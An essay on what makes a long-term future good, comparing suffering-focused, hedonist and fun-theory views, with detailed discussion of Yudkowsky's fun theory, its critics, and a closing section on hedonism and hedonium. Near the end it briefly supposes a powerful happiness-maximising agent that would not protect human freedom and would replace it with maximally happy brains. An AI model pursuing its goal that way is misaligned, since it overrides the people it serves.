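# What makes a future good: freedom from suffering, or rich positive experience? The case of fun theory

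## What it means to call a future good

People who compare humanity's possible long-term futures disagree about what makes one better than another. Some count only the suffering a future contains. Others weigh its pleasure against its pain. Still others follow fun theory, which the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky set out in a series of blog posts in 2008 and 2009. Yudkowsky argues that a very good future would be varied, challenging and real as well as enjoyable.

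Parts of the dispute are ancient. Plato had Socrates and Protagoras discuss whether the good life is simply the most pleasant one, and Epicurus described happiness as an undisturbed calm of mind. But the range of futures to choose from has changed. A civilisation with far better technology than today's might decide what kinds of minds exist, how many there are, and what they can feel. The disagreement could then determine what happens to a galaxy, even though it makes little difference to how anyone treats a neighbour.

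What makes a future good is a separate question from how likely a good future is, though the two are easy to confuse. Even if only a very particular kind of civilisation would be worth much, a good future could still be likely, because people might aim at exactly that kind. *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term future, makes a comparison with aircraft. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, yet aircraft are everywhere because engineers set out to build them. Similarly, a person who expects the future to go well may have great confidence in humanity, or merely low standards. Nobody can estimate the chance of a good future without first knowing which futures count as good.

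### Axiology

In *Population axiology*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves describes an axiology as the part of an ethical theory that orders states of affairs from better to worse overall. In this field, a state of affairs is the whole history of the universe, not its condition at one moment. A future that passes through a terrible century before reaching a golden age therefore gets a single ranking that takes both periods into account.

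An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better than others, not of how one ought to act. Consequentialists hold that the right act is whichever one has the best outcome. Many philosophers reject that. They think some acts, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong even when the outcome would be better, or that people may sometimes put their own projects ahead of the general good. Greaves argues that these philosophers still need an axiology, because no plausible ethics leaves out overall good entirely. A few philosophers disagree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008), Philippa Foot argued that calling something simply "good" is shorthand for saying it is good for some unmentioned person. If Foot is right, the question of which future is better has no answer until someone specifies whom it is better for.

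Axiologists care mostly about intrinsic value, the value a thing has apart from what it leads to. Money, by contrast, is good because of what it buys. The distinction matters here because people with opposed theories of value often want the same things. Hedonists hold that only pleasant and unpleasant experience makes a life better or worse in itself. They can want friendship as much as anyone, but they would give it up if something else produced more pleasure.

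Ranking whole futures also requires a rule for combining the wellbeing of different lives. Greaves starts with the two simplest rules, which rank futures by total wellbeing (totalism) or by average wellbeing (averagism). These can disagree when populations differ in size. For example, ten billion people at wellbeing level 8 have a total wellbeing of 80 billion, and a hundred billion people at level 1 have a total of 100 billion, so totalists prefer the larger population while averagists prefer the smaller one.

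Both rules have counterintuitive implications. Totalists must accept that, for any population of splendid lives, a large enough population of lives barely worth living would be better. Averagists must sometimes prefer adding a few miserable people to adding many moderately happy ones, because the moderately happy people would lower the average more. Greaves surveys proofs that no axiology can satisfy every condition that looks compelling at first sight. Awkward implications are therefore not enough on their own to reject a view, since the alternatives have them too.

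### Three accounts of wellbeing

Wellbeing is what is good *for* someone in itself, or how well a life goes for the person living it. Philosophers usually sort accounts of wellbeing into three kinds, and a thought experiment by Robert Nozick, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, quickly shows where they disagree. In it, a machine would give a person, for life, whatever experiences that person thought most valuable or enjoyable, such as the experience of writing a great novel or bringing about world peace. The machine never breaks down, and nobody attached to it knows they are attached. Would plugging in be good for that person?

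Hedonists have to answer yes as long as the machine gives a better balance of pleasure over pain than ordinary life does, because they think wellbeing consists only of that balance.

Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires come true. Someone who wants to write a great novel doesn't fulfill that desire on the machine, which gives only the impression of having written one. But people can desire almost anything. John Rawls imagined a brilliant Harvard mathematician who knows all the options and still wants most to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. If desire theorists are right, counting grass is the best life for that mathematician. Some philosophers accept this and others find it absurd.

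Objective list theorists think that several things are good for people whether or not they want them, typically including knowledge, friendship and pleasure. Of these, the machine supplies pleasure but not friendship. Critics call such lists elitist because they seem to imply that a person's life could be going well even if they neither enjoy nor want anything in it. One reply is a hybrid account, in which the items on the list count only when the person enjoys or wants them.

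The choice among the three accounts makes little difference to most practical decisions today. A family that escapes poverty has less pain and more pleasure, gets more of what it wants, and has a better chance of education and of time with friends, so the same help is right on all three accounts. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, a 2025 essay on how hard a very good future is to reach, treats this agreement as a contingent fact about the present world. We usually help people by giving them things that are useful for nearly any purpose, such as money or health, and the items on an objective list usually also improve how life feels. The essay compares the three accounts to mathematical curves that pass through the same few known points but can take very different values further out.

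Designed beings are a more extreme case. An engineer could make a being that lives in constant bliss but has no knowledge, no friends and nothing to do, or one whose every preference comes true but who feels hardly any pleasure. The three accounts then imply conflicting choices, and following the wrong one would lose an enormous amount of value. Forethought describes a future full of "happiness machines", which are blissful but lack autonomy and growth. On an objective list account, such a future might lose nearly everything of value. But if conscious experience is all that matters, a civilisation of striving, accomplished people could be just as great a waste, because the same resources could have supported happiness machines.

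Allowing more than one account of wellbeing might soften this conflict. Most philosophers assume that a single account fits every being whose life can go well or badly, including animals and, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds, perhaps AI. A minority think that different accounts might suit different kinds of being, such as children and adults. They could say that bliss is the whole good for a mind built for bliss, but not for a human being. We would then know how to treat each kind of mind once it exists, but not which kind to create.

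### Putting a number on a future

An ordering ranks futures but doesn't measure how much better one is than another. To get numbers, Forethought takes a method that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed for measuring a person's preferences and applies it to betterness. The method needs two fixed points. Extinction, meaning that the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor takes its place, gets the value 0. The best feasible future, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, gets the value 1.

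Any other future then gets its number from a gamble. Take a future in which a hundred billion people live in our solar system, all of them free and wonderfully happy, with no war and next to no suffering. Forethought calls it common-sense utopia. Compare a guarantee of that future with a gamble that offers the best feasible future with probability *p* and extinction otherwise. When *p* is 0.99, the gamble may well be better. When *p* is 0.5, the guarantee probably is. Somewhere in between there is a value of *p* at which the two are equally good, and that value is the future's score. In symbols, where *v*(F) is the value of a future F:

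*v*(F) = *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

If the balance falls at 0.8, common-sense utopia is worth 0.8. That makes it a mostly-great future, one with more than half the value of the best feasible future. It falls short of a eutopia, or near-best future, which would need at least 0.9.

The score of 0.8 depends on the axiology. In one of Forethought's illustrations, a happy solar system scores 0.8 if value levels off as a civilisation grows. If value keeps rising in proportion to the resources a civilisation uses well, the same solar system scores 0.0001, because nearly every star in reach has gone unused. On that second axiology, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, is better than guaranteed common-sense utopia. Forethought calls views on which only a narrow range of futures is mostly great "fussy", and those on which a wide range is mostly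 great "easygoing".

Some futures are worse than extinction, so no gamble between extinction (0) and the best feasible future (1) is equally bad. We can value such a future by finding the gamble between it and the best feasible future that is exactly as good as extinction. If that gamble gives a 90% chance of the best feasible future and a 10% chance of the bad one, then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × *v* = 0, so the bad future's value, *v*, is −9.

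A future can score low without being bleak. A participant in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against reading a number like 0.00001 as "barren", since our own world with all harm and pain removed might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible. Forethought also separates hoping for a gamble from choosing it, since a person might think the gamble has the higher value and still think it very wrong to take so large a risk with other people's lives.

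The method also works only for axiologies that meet certain conditions:

- Completeness: of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing the same third prospect, in the same proportion, into two others does not change which of them is better.

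Reasonable people hold views that violate these conditions. Someone may think that a civilisation devoted to art cannot be compared with one devoted to contemplation, which violates completeness. Someone else may think that no amount of happiness makes up for the worst suffering, so that even a tiny chance of such suffering can make a gamble not worth taking, however good the other outcome. This violates continuity. The scale is convenient for views that fit it, but failing to fit does not make a view mistaken.

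### Five imagined futures

The following five cases make the differences easier to see. In each, the same matter and energy are available, and the only minds in the universe are those described.

1. Empty. There are no sentient beings, and there never will be any.
2. Calm. A great many people live untroubled lives. They feel as people do when they are deep in meditation or absorbed in easy work. Nobody has strong pleasures, and nobody misses them.
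3. Repeated bliss. One intensely pleasant experience exists in as many copies as the matter allows. Each copy might be a short, simple experience running on a computer the size of a sugar cube. There are no friendships or discoveries, and no copy differs from the next.
4. Rich with some suffering. A vast civilisation has science, art, love, hard projects and thousands of ways to live. Nearly everyone in it is very glad to be alive. A few suffer so terribly that their lives are worse than no life at all.
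5. Rich without suffering. The civilisation is the same, except that nobody in it suffers. Whether lives full of difficulty could really be like that is a fair question. The fifth case takes for granted that they could.

The empty future differs slightly from extinction as defined on the scale, because wild animals, and perhaps minds elsewhere, would survive the end of humanity. We can still score it 0 when comparing these five futures.

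Nearly everyone prefers the fifth future to the fourth, but there is little agreement beyond that. Fun theorists put the rich future without suffering first and count repeated bliss as a failure. LessWrong's *Fun Theory*, a summary on the forum that hosts Yudkowsky's posts, explains that a life worth living takes love, learning, challenge and much else that bliss alone leaves out. Hedonists who add up pleasure across all minds put repeated bliss first, because it is defined as the use of the matter that yields the most pleasure. They see the calm future as a huge missed opportunity.

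Suffering-focused views give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness. On the strictest of them, no future is better than the empty one, and the calm, blissful and rich futures without suffering only equal it. Gloor (2017) argues in *Tranquilism* that a moment of experience with no craving for change is already as good as it can be, which is why calm could equal bliss. Ajantaival (2022), a researcher at the Center for Reducing Suffering, accepts that a near-perfect paradise containing a single slightly troubled life would rank below no world at all, though only in theory and not as advice about what to do. Anyone who ranks the five futures this way cannot use the 0-to-1 scale on them, because the best of them and the empty one have the same value.

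## Fun theory: a good future is varied, challenging and real

Fun theory answers an old complaint about utopian literature. In *Why Socialists Don't Believe in Fun* (also published as *Can Socialists Be Happy?*), George Orwell (1943) observed that writers had been designing perfect societies for centuries and that hardly anyone would want to live in one. H. G. Wells imagined a world without war, poverty, disease or overwork. Everybody wants to abolish those things, but few people want to live in the world that remains, which Orwell compared to a hygienic garden suburb. Jonathan Swift wrote brilliantly about human folly but failed with the Houyhnhnms, the wise horses of *Gulliver's Travels*, who have no quarrels or passions and seem rather glad to die. Christian writers describe Hell in detail but give Heaven little beyond gold, jewels and hymns.

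Orwell made an exception for Charles Dickens. He found the Cratchit family's dinner in *A Christmas Carol* convincing because the Cratchits are poor and Christmas comes once a year. He compared utopian writers to a man with toothache who thinks happiness consists in not having toothache. They take something that is valuable because it is temporary, such as rest after overwork, and make it permanent, which removes the contrast that made it pleasant.

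People may be unable to imagine happiness except as relief. A much stronger claim is that happiness is only relief. If that were true, lasting happiness would be impossible, and Gloor's calm, in which nobody craves any change, might be the most a future could offer. Orwell's evidence comes mainly from books, so it bears on what people can imagine, and he left the stronger claim open. He concluded that socialists should aim at human brotherhood, not happiness, and should not try to describe a perfect world in detail.

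Yudkowsky thinks that authors fail at utopias for a reason they could correct. According to *Eutopia is Scary*, one of the posts in the series, they want to show how wonderful life would be under their favourite political system, so they make it comforting and safe. A world that was really better would upset a visitor from ours. Benjamin Franklin, brought to the present, would be delighted by some of it and horrified by other parts, including some that are improvements. (Yudkowsky uses "eutopia" for any very good future, without Forethought's 90% threshold.)

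A life can also make a dull story without being dull to live. Yudkowsky (2002) argued in *Singularity Fun Theory*, an early version of the theory, that because readers' emotions evolved for a hostile world, stories about people in danger will always make more sense to them than stories about safe people, even if the safe people are having a better time. Still, the failure of utopian fiction has practical effects. As LessWrong points out, people who can't picture a future they would want to live in have less reason to work for one, and critics of life extension routinely cite the prospect of endless boredom.

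### What a good life would contain

Yudkowsky's *31 Laws of Fun* (2009) condenses the series into advice for authors and futurists. Its first suggestion is to imagine a typical day for someone who has lived in the new world for a while, because people judge promises by their present troubles. A tired, poor peasant is delighted to hear of a heaven with no work and streets of gold, but may be bored two months after arriving. Yudkowsky also warns against activities that people think they ought to enjoy. He suspects that few believers would like singing hymns forever, but they can hardly admit it.

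In *High Challenge* (2008), Yudkowsky starts from a prophecy that machines will do all the work and people will play computer games instead. But games take effort, so someone writes software to help with the hard parts. It would be simpler to make the games easy, and simplest of all to display a screen that reads "YOU WIN" forever. Yudkowsky thinks this goes wrong because people who want to get rid of work really want to get rid of drudgery, and he argues that they should put better work in its place. Commenters on the post disagreed about what makes games fun. One, who had spent just over a thousand hours on the online game *World of Warcraft*, credited clear goals and a steady trickle of rewards more than difficulty. Another said that a game was no fun without repeated failure.

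Novelty matters because people generalise. Someone who has never seen a Rubik's Cube can learn a lot from solving one, including the idea of a sequence of moves that changes a few pieces and leaves the rest alone. A second scrambled cube may still be hard, but the solver will learn less from it. *In Praise of Boredom* defines something as novel if it contains a learnable element that earlier insights don't cover, so a cube with different stickers would not be very novel.

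Yudkowsky also wants each person's life to keep getting better. People get used to good fortune, and early studies found that lottery winners were not significantly happier than average a few years or even months later. Continual improvement might offset this effect. The improvements should be partly surprising, so that people look forward to the future without knowing exactly what will happen.

People's bodies and senses also need enough to do, and a windowless office leaves them mostly idle. Yudkowsky proposes making people's surroundings more like the savanna where their ancestors lived, or changing brains and bodies so that new kinds of environment fully engage them. He would generally try changing environments before minds, because changing minds is harder and ethically riskier.

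Hunter-gatherers made their own bows, baskets and flutes, whereas most people now rely on tools that they couldn't make and don't understand. LessWrong's summary of *Living By Your Own Strength* (2008) accepts that today's civilisation depends on specialisation, but says that a civilisation with more power than it needs could reverse this trend. Utopian fiction often gives its characters a growing number of buttons whose effects are harder and harder to understand. Yudkowsky would rather know what the characters can do for themselves, and thinks that they should seem more formidable than people today.

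People also need to choose their own course. Playing one great video game after another doesn't make a life story, because nothing in one game matters to the next. Living out a plan written by a benevolent power doesn't make one either. Yudkowsky suggests putting the benevolence into the rules, since a world with good, stable rules that apply to everyone can be much kinder than ours without anyone steering individual lives. Vastly superior beings cause trouble even when they mean well, because they make everyone else a minor character, as the machines do in Iain Banks's Culture novels. Yudkowsky expects that powerful AI could be neither conscious nor meddlesome, in which case it could help people without overshadowing them.

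Ordinary people can overshadow each other too. Our ancestors lived in bands of about fifty people, where a person had a fair chance of being the best at something and some real influence over the group's decisions. Almost nobody has either in a population of billions.

Needing other people is part of what makes life interesting. Other minds are among the most complicated things anyone deals with, and sympathy makes dealing with them different from operating a machine. So Yudkowsky opposes artificially perfect romantic partners, which would simplify people's lives in the wrong way. He does not want to preserve every difficulty, though, since some frustrations have no solution and no point.

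Extra options can do harm, even if people are free to refuse them. People feel losses more strongly than equal gains, so someone who must pick one of several very different options may dwell on the ones they gave up. A shortcut past a challenge makes the challenge feel less real, even to someone who never takes it. Constant access to a dangerously addictive drug is worse, because a single lapse in a lifetime could be enough. But stopping capable adults from hurting themselves may be too much interference. Yudkowsky's compromise is to put dangerous options behind locks so difficult that anyone skilled enough to open one will understand the risk.

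Finally, a good future would have few victims to rescue, so its people would need other purposes, such as friendship, truth or shared projects. Yudkowsky's 2002 essay explains why altruism would be difficult in such a future. To help someone in a way that matters, you have to give them something they badly want and can't get alone, such as a kingdom in an online game. But if they want it that badly, they will be unhappy if they don't get it. A civilisation could keep a limited amount of unhappiness for this purpose, or change people's emotions so that giving a large benefit feels as satisfying as preventing a disaster. Yudkowsky doesn't choose between the two, but someone with a suffering-focused view would strongly prefer changing people's emotions.

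### Why fun is more than a feeling

In fun theory, fun depends on what people are doing and whether it is real, as well as on how they feel. In Yudkowsky's example of a race, it matters that the other runners are real, that nobody has chosen the winner in advance, and that the runner uses skill and willpower instead of pressing a button marked "Win". It also matters that someone conscious experiences the race, since a program could imitate it trillions of times a second without anyone experiencing it.

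The same applies to love. Someone can care whether they love a human being or a realistic chatbot without feelings, even if they would never find out. They care about the other person, not their own state of mind. If the two cases feel the same to the lover, hedonists have to treat them as equally good for the lover, just as they do with Nozick's machine. Fun theory is closer to the hybrid accounts of wellbeing, since it requires both the experience of love and a real person to love.

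Yudkowsky distinguishes goals that are good to *satisfy* from goals that are good to *pursue*. Curing cancer is the first kind. If an alien offered a cure for thirty dollars, researchers should take it, however much they would have enjoyed twenty years of work. But such a goal ends once somebody reaches it, so goals like this can't give a civilisation something to do for millions of years. Yudkowsky argues that for that we need to value processes that unfold over time, not only the state of the world at the end.

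A commenter objected that this makes no difference, because memories are part of the brain's present state. But a brain could contain a perfect memory of a race its owner never ran. Its present state would match a real runner's exactly, and only the history would differ. Anyone who thinks the real runner has something more must value the history.

The reality of an achievement seems to be a matter of degree, and fun theory has no standard for how much is enough. Yudkowsky notes that runners did not design their own leg muscles, so a race between robot cars is a purer contest between their designers. When a commenter replied that the designers did not make their own brains either, Yudkowsky answered that the contest was only "purer", not pure.

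Fun theory also gives only a short answer to people who would be content with passive bliss. Yudkowsky does not want to become "a happy blob" and takes that as sufficient justification, but this seems to give someone with the opposite preference no reason to agree. In the comments, one reader remarked that people turned into pure pleasure would never want it to stop. Another answered that people with jelly in place of their brains wouldn't complain either. The second reader is right that a lack of complaints doesn't show that a change was good, but it doesn't show that the change was bad either.

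### Would fun run out?

In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, a character named Peer lives in a computer simulation and can alter his own mind. He has mastered higher mathematics and written over three hundred comic operas. When we meet him he is carving table legs, has finished 162,329 of them, and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching two hundred thousand. Yudkowsky wrote *Complex Novelty* (2008) partly in reply to this passage, which he found horrifying. By the last table leg, Peer is learning nothing that the earlier ones had not taught him. (One commenter read the novel differently. Software picks Peer's hobbies at random, so the table legs needn't mean that he has run out of better ones.)

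The worry is that learning uses up fun. Nobody can have the same insight twice, and an insight is deep because it makes many other problems easy. Smarter minds learn faster, so they should get bored sooner, just as a human would get bored in an afternoon with tasks that can occupy a chimpanzee for a lifetime.

Yudkowsky argues that a problem is fun when it lies between the trivial and the impossible for the mind attempting it. A Rubik's Cube is no fun for a chimpanzee, which can't understand it at all. The range of fun problems shifts as a mind develops, because learning makes some problems too easy and brings others within reach. Solving the cube, for instance, makes it easier to invent group theory. Increases in intelligence shift the range in the same way, but on a larger scale. Judging from the difference between chimpanzees and humans, Yudkowsky thinks the new range is far larger than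 the old one.

He also offers a rough calculation. A mind with *N* bits of storage can represent up to 2^*N* different problems, but fewer will be fun, because most will be trivial, hopeless or too much like others. If the number of fun problems grows only as *N*², a mind with 10^15 bits (an illustrative figure) would still have 10^30 of them. At one per second, they would last about 3 × 10^22 years, over a trillion times the age of the universe.

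However, the number depends entirely on the assumed growth rate, which nobody has measured. Yudkowsky admitted in 2002 that he lacked the mathematics to prove that fun grows exponentially with intelligence. The comparison between chimpanzees and humans is encouraging, but it covers only one step up in intelligence, and the next might be different. Mathematics could have a limited number of insights as deep as those a child gets from a first Rubik's Cube.

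Yudkowsky cites the Busy Beaver numbers against that possibility. A Turing machine is a simple abstract computer that follows a fixed table of instructions, and its size is the number of states in the table. BB(*N*) is the largest number of steps that any *N*-state machine that eventually stops can take. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107, and mathematicians proved in 2024 that the fifth is 47,176,870. No single program can calculate BB(*N*) for every *N*. If one could, we could use it to determine whether any given machine ever stops, because an *N*-state machine still running after BB(*N*) steps will run forever. Turing proved that no program can determine this for every machine.

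So larger machines keep behaving in ways that no fixed method can predict. Yudkowsky takes this to suggest, though not prove, that there is an endless supply of insights that don't reduce to earlier ones. Even if he is right, endless novelty need not be fun. One commenter compared eternity spent proving useless theorems to the punishment of Sisyphus. To address this, the 2002 essay proposes redesigning emotions so that people would care about new problems as they now care about food or sex, and would get satisfaction from each part of the work as well as from the solution. Yudkowsky conceded that such drives would be arbitrary, but the human taste for fat is arbitrary too.

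Physics might set a limit even if mathematics doesn't. Suppose that a life must get 2% better every year and that the fun a mind can have grows with the cube of its size. The mind must then grow by about 0.66% a year, which makes it ten times larger every 350 years. The observable universe has around 10^80 atoms, so the mind could grow tenfold at most eighty times, which would take roughly 28,000 years. That is Yudkowsky's estimate of the maximum lifespan on these assumptions, and it starts from a mind made of one atom. A human brain has about 10^26 atoms, so a person would have nearer 19,000 years. People satisfied with a fixed amount of improvement each year, instead of a fixed percentage, could live enormously longer. Because the demand for continuous improvement limits lifespan in this way, it matters whether a good life needs it.

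### Williams on the tedium of immortality

The British philosopher Bernard Williams argued in *The Makropulos Case* (1973) that an endless life would become unbearable no matter what the universe contained. The title refers to a play by Karel Čapek whose heroine, Elina Makropulos, drank an elixir of life and has been 42 for three hundred years. She has become cold and indifferent, and finally refuses to take the elixir again.

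Williams thought that Elina's boredom was no accident. We want some things only if we will be alive, such as dinner tonight. Other desires, such as wanting to finish a book or see a child grow up, give us a reason to stay alive. Williams called these categorical desires. If Elina keeps the same character, eventually everything meaningful that could happen to someone like her will have happened, and she will run out of categorical desires. If her character changes enough to give her new ones, it is unclear why the woman who drank the elixir should want that future for herself.

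John Martin Fischer's best-known reply, in *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994), is that not all pleasures wear out. Someone who climbs a mountain to overcome a fear of heights may have no reason to do it twice, but people keep returning to music, good food, sex or prayer. A well-spaced mixture of such pleasures could last indefinitely. This seems true of many people, but the reply is awkward for fun theorists because they value novelty that teaches something. A life of familiar pleasures in rotation is pleasanter than Peer's workshop, but it also lacks some of that novelty.

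Fun theorists can answer instead that Elina's mind, like her body, stayed at 42, so no new problems came within her reach. That answers the argument from boredom but raises the one about identity. After enough growth, Yudkowsky's future self might be the size of a galaxy. He responds that he doesn't need to feel attached to anything so remote. He wants to live one more day, expects to want the same tomorrow, and is content to let each later self look ahead in turn. Philosophers have long disputed whether one person survives a chain of small changes, and fun theory doesn't settle the question.

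Williams's argument is about individuals, and a future can be good without anyone in it living forever. A person born a million years from now could still find the Rubik's Cube new. If immortality turned out to be tedious, a civilisation could give people long but finite lives, or let them decide when to die.

### What is left to do in a solved world

Even an unlimited supply of problems may not help if nobody needs the solutions. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom examines this difficulty in *Deep Utopia* (2024). According to Scott Alexander's *Book Review: Deep Utopia*, Bostrom calls most earlier utopias "shallow". They still have scarcity, sickness and death, but a better government shares out the resources and everyone gets good healthcare. Bostrom instead considers a world that has solved all such problems.

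Technology could remove the need for paid work and also the practical point of many leisure activities. People who exercise for their health could take a pill instead, and people who study to gain knowledge could have it put directly into their brains. Parents might find that a machine looked after their children better than they could. In Bostrom's world, people could also reshape their own minds to remove boredom, but they could not easily get a reason to make an effort.

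Bostrom offers several partial answers. Pleasure and experiences with rich content, such as the appreciation of beauty, would remain. People could do things for their own sake. They could also adopt artificial purposes, as players do when they accept the rules of a game. And some purposes could survive because of other people. If your friend wants a poem from *you*, no machine can supply it. This last answer fits fun theory's emphasis on other people and resembles the shared social games in Yudkowsky's 2002 essay.

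In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the Canadian philosopher Bernard Suits had already argued that people with nothing left to achieve would spend their time on games. He described playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Christopher Yorke objects that we have no clear idea what these games would be like, so we can't tell whether Suits's ideal makes sense. A possible answer comes from a commenter on *High Challenge*, who suggested that Neolithic people wondering what their descendants would do without hunger or disease might have guessed at more complicated art and sports, but probably not at full-time mathematicians.

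Shortcuts are a harder problem for fun theory. Suppose that people can copy an insight directly from one brain to another. A commenter on *Complex Novelty* argued that learning it this way would take no real effort, while learning it the old way would mean pretending that the new way didn't exist, so neither would be a real victory. This is Yudkowsky's own point about harmful options applied to a whole civilisation, since everybody in Bostrom's solved world knows that there is always a shortcut.

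Fun theorists could keep some shortcuts out of reach, but someone would have to decide which ones. They could instead change how people feel about shortcuts. In 2002, Yudkowsky was willing to switch off the part of human emotion that treats a challenge as real only if it is unavoidable. Many people already manage something like this, such as marathon runners, who care about running a distance they could drive. But other efforts in a marathon runner's life still matter, and we don't know how satisfying life would be if every challenge were as avoidable as a marathon.

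### Whose idea of fun?

Fun theory takes its values from people as they are. According to LessWrong, humans have no other basis for a value system, though they may drop some values, such as bloodlust, on reflection. This leaves the theory open to the objection that it treats one person's values as everyone's. In *Local Ordinances of Fun*, the LessWrong writer Alicorn (2012) went through the theory's laws and found many of them unappealing. Alicorn saw nothing wrong with a life that stayed at the same wonderful level forever, since a life that became tedious would no longer be at that level. Alicorn also strongly disliked the law about pleasant surprises, and often wants people to just say what they know instead of leaving it to be discovered.

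Alicorn's best example concerns the law about living by one's own strength, which leaves out what people do for each other. Hunter-gatherers made things for themselves, but they also ate food that others had caught and listened to music that others played. Someone who wants to play the flute now should not have to wait centuries until they carve one themselves. Alicorn planned to try making butter some day, but was glad that making scrambled eggs didn't require it.

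Some of the laws also withhold things from people, and unless the designers of a future lie, its inhabitants will know that somebody decided what they couldn't have. Alicorn compared being made to overcome such obstacles to busywork at school. If an AI could easily solve a problem and refuses to, the struggle to solve it is artificial, and people who don't enjoy that struggle will resent it.

Vladimir Nesov, a commenter, replied that the laws were never meant as rules for an AI to enforce. In his view, the series teaches readers to notice what is wrong with proposed utopias, and one of its lessons is that any simple set of rules for a good world will have flaws like these. The text supports this reading, because Yudkowsky addresses writers, admits that he has left out humour, and leaves the reader to work out how to satisfy all the laws at once. Nesov's reply deals with the danger of enforcing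 the laws, but it doesn't show that they are sound advice, and advice to novelists can generalise badly too.

Alicorn may have read some of the laws too literally. Robert Miles pointed out that Yudkowsky only wants surroundings that engage the senses more fully than a windowless office does, and are closer to the savanna in that respect. This did not persuade Alicorn. Another commenter, Will Sawin, thought a world's rules could be tailored to each inhabitant. For example, a devoted flautist could start with a flute and earn everything else by playing it. But someone would have to know each person very well to write such rules, and the result might resemble the choreographed life that Yudkowsky warns against.

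*Artificial Fun* (Ziesche and Yampolskiy, 2016) takes variety much further by considering the vast range of possible minds, well beyond human ones, and discussing which non-boring activities each type could reach. On this approach, a law such as "challenges should match ability" could hold very widely, while one about savannas might apply only to animals like us.

The discussion under Alicorn's post offers only anecdotes about how much people's tastes differ. A commenter called taw noted that the inhabitants of literary utopias never watch videos of kittens, though real people, with the whole internet to choose from, do so for hours. Taw concluded that people's tastes are much more mundane than utopian writers suppose, and that people have little interest in violence. Another commenter pointed to popular forums full of violence. A third disliked the treatment of the lower castes in Aldous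 Huxley's *Brave New World* but was otherwise eager to live there. Online behaviour is also weak evidence about what is good for people, since some of it is compulsive.

Freedom alone would not satisfy everyone when tastes differ this much. *A Free Utopia*, a LessWrong post from the same week, proposed a world whose basic rule forbids people to restrict each other's freedom. A critic noted that the rule did not bind the AI police who would enforce it. Shortcuts are also a problem, because some people would enjoy a challenge only if there were no easy way round it, while others would want the easy way to be there. Being free to refuse a shortcut doesn't give the first group what they want, and removing it takes something from everyone else.

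## Hedonism: a good future contains as much pleasure as possible

Hedonists think that whether obstacles improve a life depends only on how that life feels to the person living it. Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of utilitarianism, wrote that nature had put humanity under "two sovereign masters", pain and pleasure. In *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*, Buscicchi (2021) finds two claims in this remark: the psychological claim that people act only to get pleasure or avoid pain, and the ethical claim that only pleasure is valuable and only pain is bad. The ethical claim is the one that matters for ranking futures, and it could be true even if people often act for other reasons.

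Philosophical hedonists judge how well a life goes by adding up its pleasure and subtracting its pain. They count later pleasures as well as immediate ones, and it doesn't matter to them whether pleasure comes from food or from ascetic spiritual practice. They don't recommend chasing quick thrills and ignoring everyone else, which is what a hedonist does in the everyday sense of the word.

Extending hedonism from one life to a whole future takes two more assumptions. The first is that a future is good only because of how well the lives in it go, and the second is that totalists are right to add up the wellbeing in those lives. A hedonist about wellbeing could reject either one, but most of the dramatic conclusions about the far future depend on both.

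### Why pleasure, and why nothing else

Someone sinking into a hot bath doesn't need a further reason to think the pleasure is good. With most other goods, it seems natural to ask what they are for. Hedonists add that something that never affects a person's consciousness can hardly be good or bad for them.

Some hedonists go further and argue that we know the value of pleasure directly. When we see a ripe tomato, we can't be mistaken about how its red looks to us, even if the tomato is an illusion. We may experience the goodness of pleasure just as directly. On this view, nobody experiences the goodness of freedom or knowledge that way, so pleasure would be the only thing whose value we could be sure of.

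The philosopher Carlsmith rejects this argument in *Against meta-ethical hedonism*. We can learn what pleasure is like through introspection, but that is one more fact about the world, and we would still need to know whether to promote pleasure. If goodness is something beyond the natural facts, we won't find it by inspecting a feeling. If goodness is a natural property, we have to work out which one, and we can't do that just by having the feeling. Carlsmith accepts that people may be more confident about pleasure than about anything else, and that hedonists have other arguments, but he argues that this one gives pleasure no special standing.

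A more promising approach is to explain why things other than pleasure seem good. John Stuart Mill compared virtue to money. People first want money for what it buys, and some then come to want it for itself, as a part of their happiness. In *Reviving Hedonism*, Fanciullo (2020) develops a present-day version called reliabilist hedonism, on which our intuitions about what is good for us track what has reliably led to enjoyment. Friends have made us happy so often that friendship looks good even when we set the happiness aside. Our high opinion of friendship would then be a sensible response to experience, but not evidence that anything besides pleasure is part of wellbeing.

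This also explains why intuitions might mislead us about strange technologies. In ordinary life, people with false friends usually end up miserable, so we recoil from false friends even in a thought experiment where they never let us down. But we would have the same experiences and intuitions if friendship were both pleasant and good in itself. Fanciullo's account therefore shows that hedonists can explain these intuitions, but not that their explanation is right.

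Yudkowsky replied to this sort of reduction before writing the fun theory series, in *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007). A writer who takes ibuprofen for a headache will feel less pain, but may care more about finishing a blog post. The reduction therefore works only if happiness is the only thing people value for its own sake, not just the most important factor in most decisions. A commenter answered that whatever someone ultimately aims at must, by convention, be happiness. That makes hedonism true by definition but useless for comparing futures, since a scientist's wish to make a real discovery would also count as a wish for happiness.

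Fun theorists agree with hedonists that a good future needs good experiences, but they think it needs other things too. Everything Yudkowsky can think of valuing involves people and their experiences somewhere. For example, he thinks a screensaver that produced beautiful pictures in a closed room, where nobody ever saw them, would have no value.

### From pleasure to hedonium

Freedom tends to make people happier, but a powerful enough agent that maximised happiness would not necessarily protect it. Arbital's *Complexity of value* explains that freedom is only one means to happiness, and such an agent would look for better ones. The best might be a huge number of brains set to maximum happiness. *Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don't Control the Long-term Future* similarly argues that once engineers can build very different minds, producing as much pleasure as possible and producing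 as many happy lives as possible become separate projects.

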